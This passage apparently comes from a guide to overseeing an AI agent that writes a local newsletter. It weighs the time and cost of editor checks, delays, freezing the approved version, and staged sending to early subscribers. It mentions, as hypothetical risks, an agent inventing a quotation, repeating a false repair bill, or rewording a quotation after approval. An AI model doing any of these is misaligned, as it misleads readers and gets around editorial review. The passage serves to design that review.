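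Suppose the agent takes 400 actions to produce an issue. At 15 seconds each, an editor would need 100 minutes to approve them all, and by the end would probably be approving them out of habit. With the checks in the table, the editor might spend 5 minutes on the plan, 24 minutes comparing 12 facts with their sources, 10 minutes on ten emails, and 11 minutes on the newsletter and the post. The total is 50 minutes, or about £33 per issue.

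Reviewing only the newsletter and the post would save 39 of those minutes. But it would leave the emails unchecked, and the editor would have to spot the false repair bill without seeing the report it came from. A site that didn't have 50 minutes for review could publish fewer items or have the agent ask for comment with a standard message that contains no allegations.

The checks also cause delays. If the agent has to wait three times for an editor who takes 20 minutes to respond, the newsletter goes out an hour later. That hardly matters for a weekly newsletter, because the agent can start the day before, but it might matter for breaking news.

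Once the editor has approved an issue, the software should save that version and send only that one. Otherwise the agent could reword a quotation, trying to improve it, after the last person has read it.

The site could also reduce the reach of a mistake by sending each issue to 200 subscribers an hour before the rest. If each of them had a 1% chance of noticing and reporting a fault, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one would report it. Those odds are plausible for a broken link or a picture of the wrong pool. But perhaps only the councillor would recognise an invented quotation, and the councillor would have just a 1% chance of being among the first 200. The agent would therefore still have to match every quotation to a recording before sending the first email.
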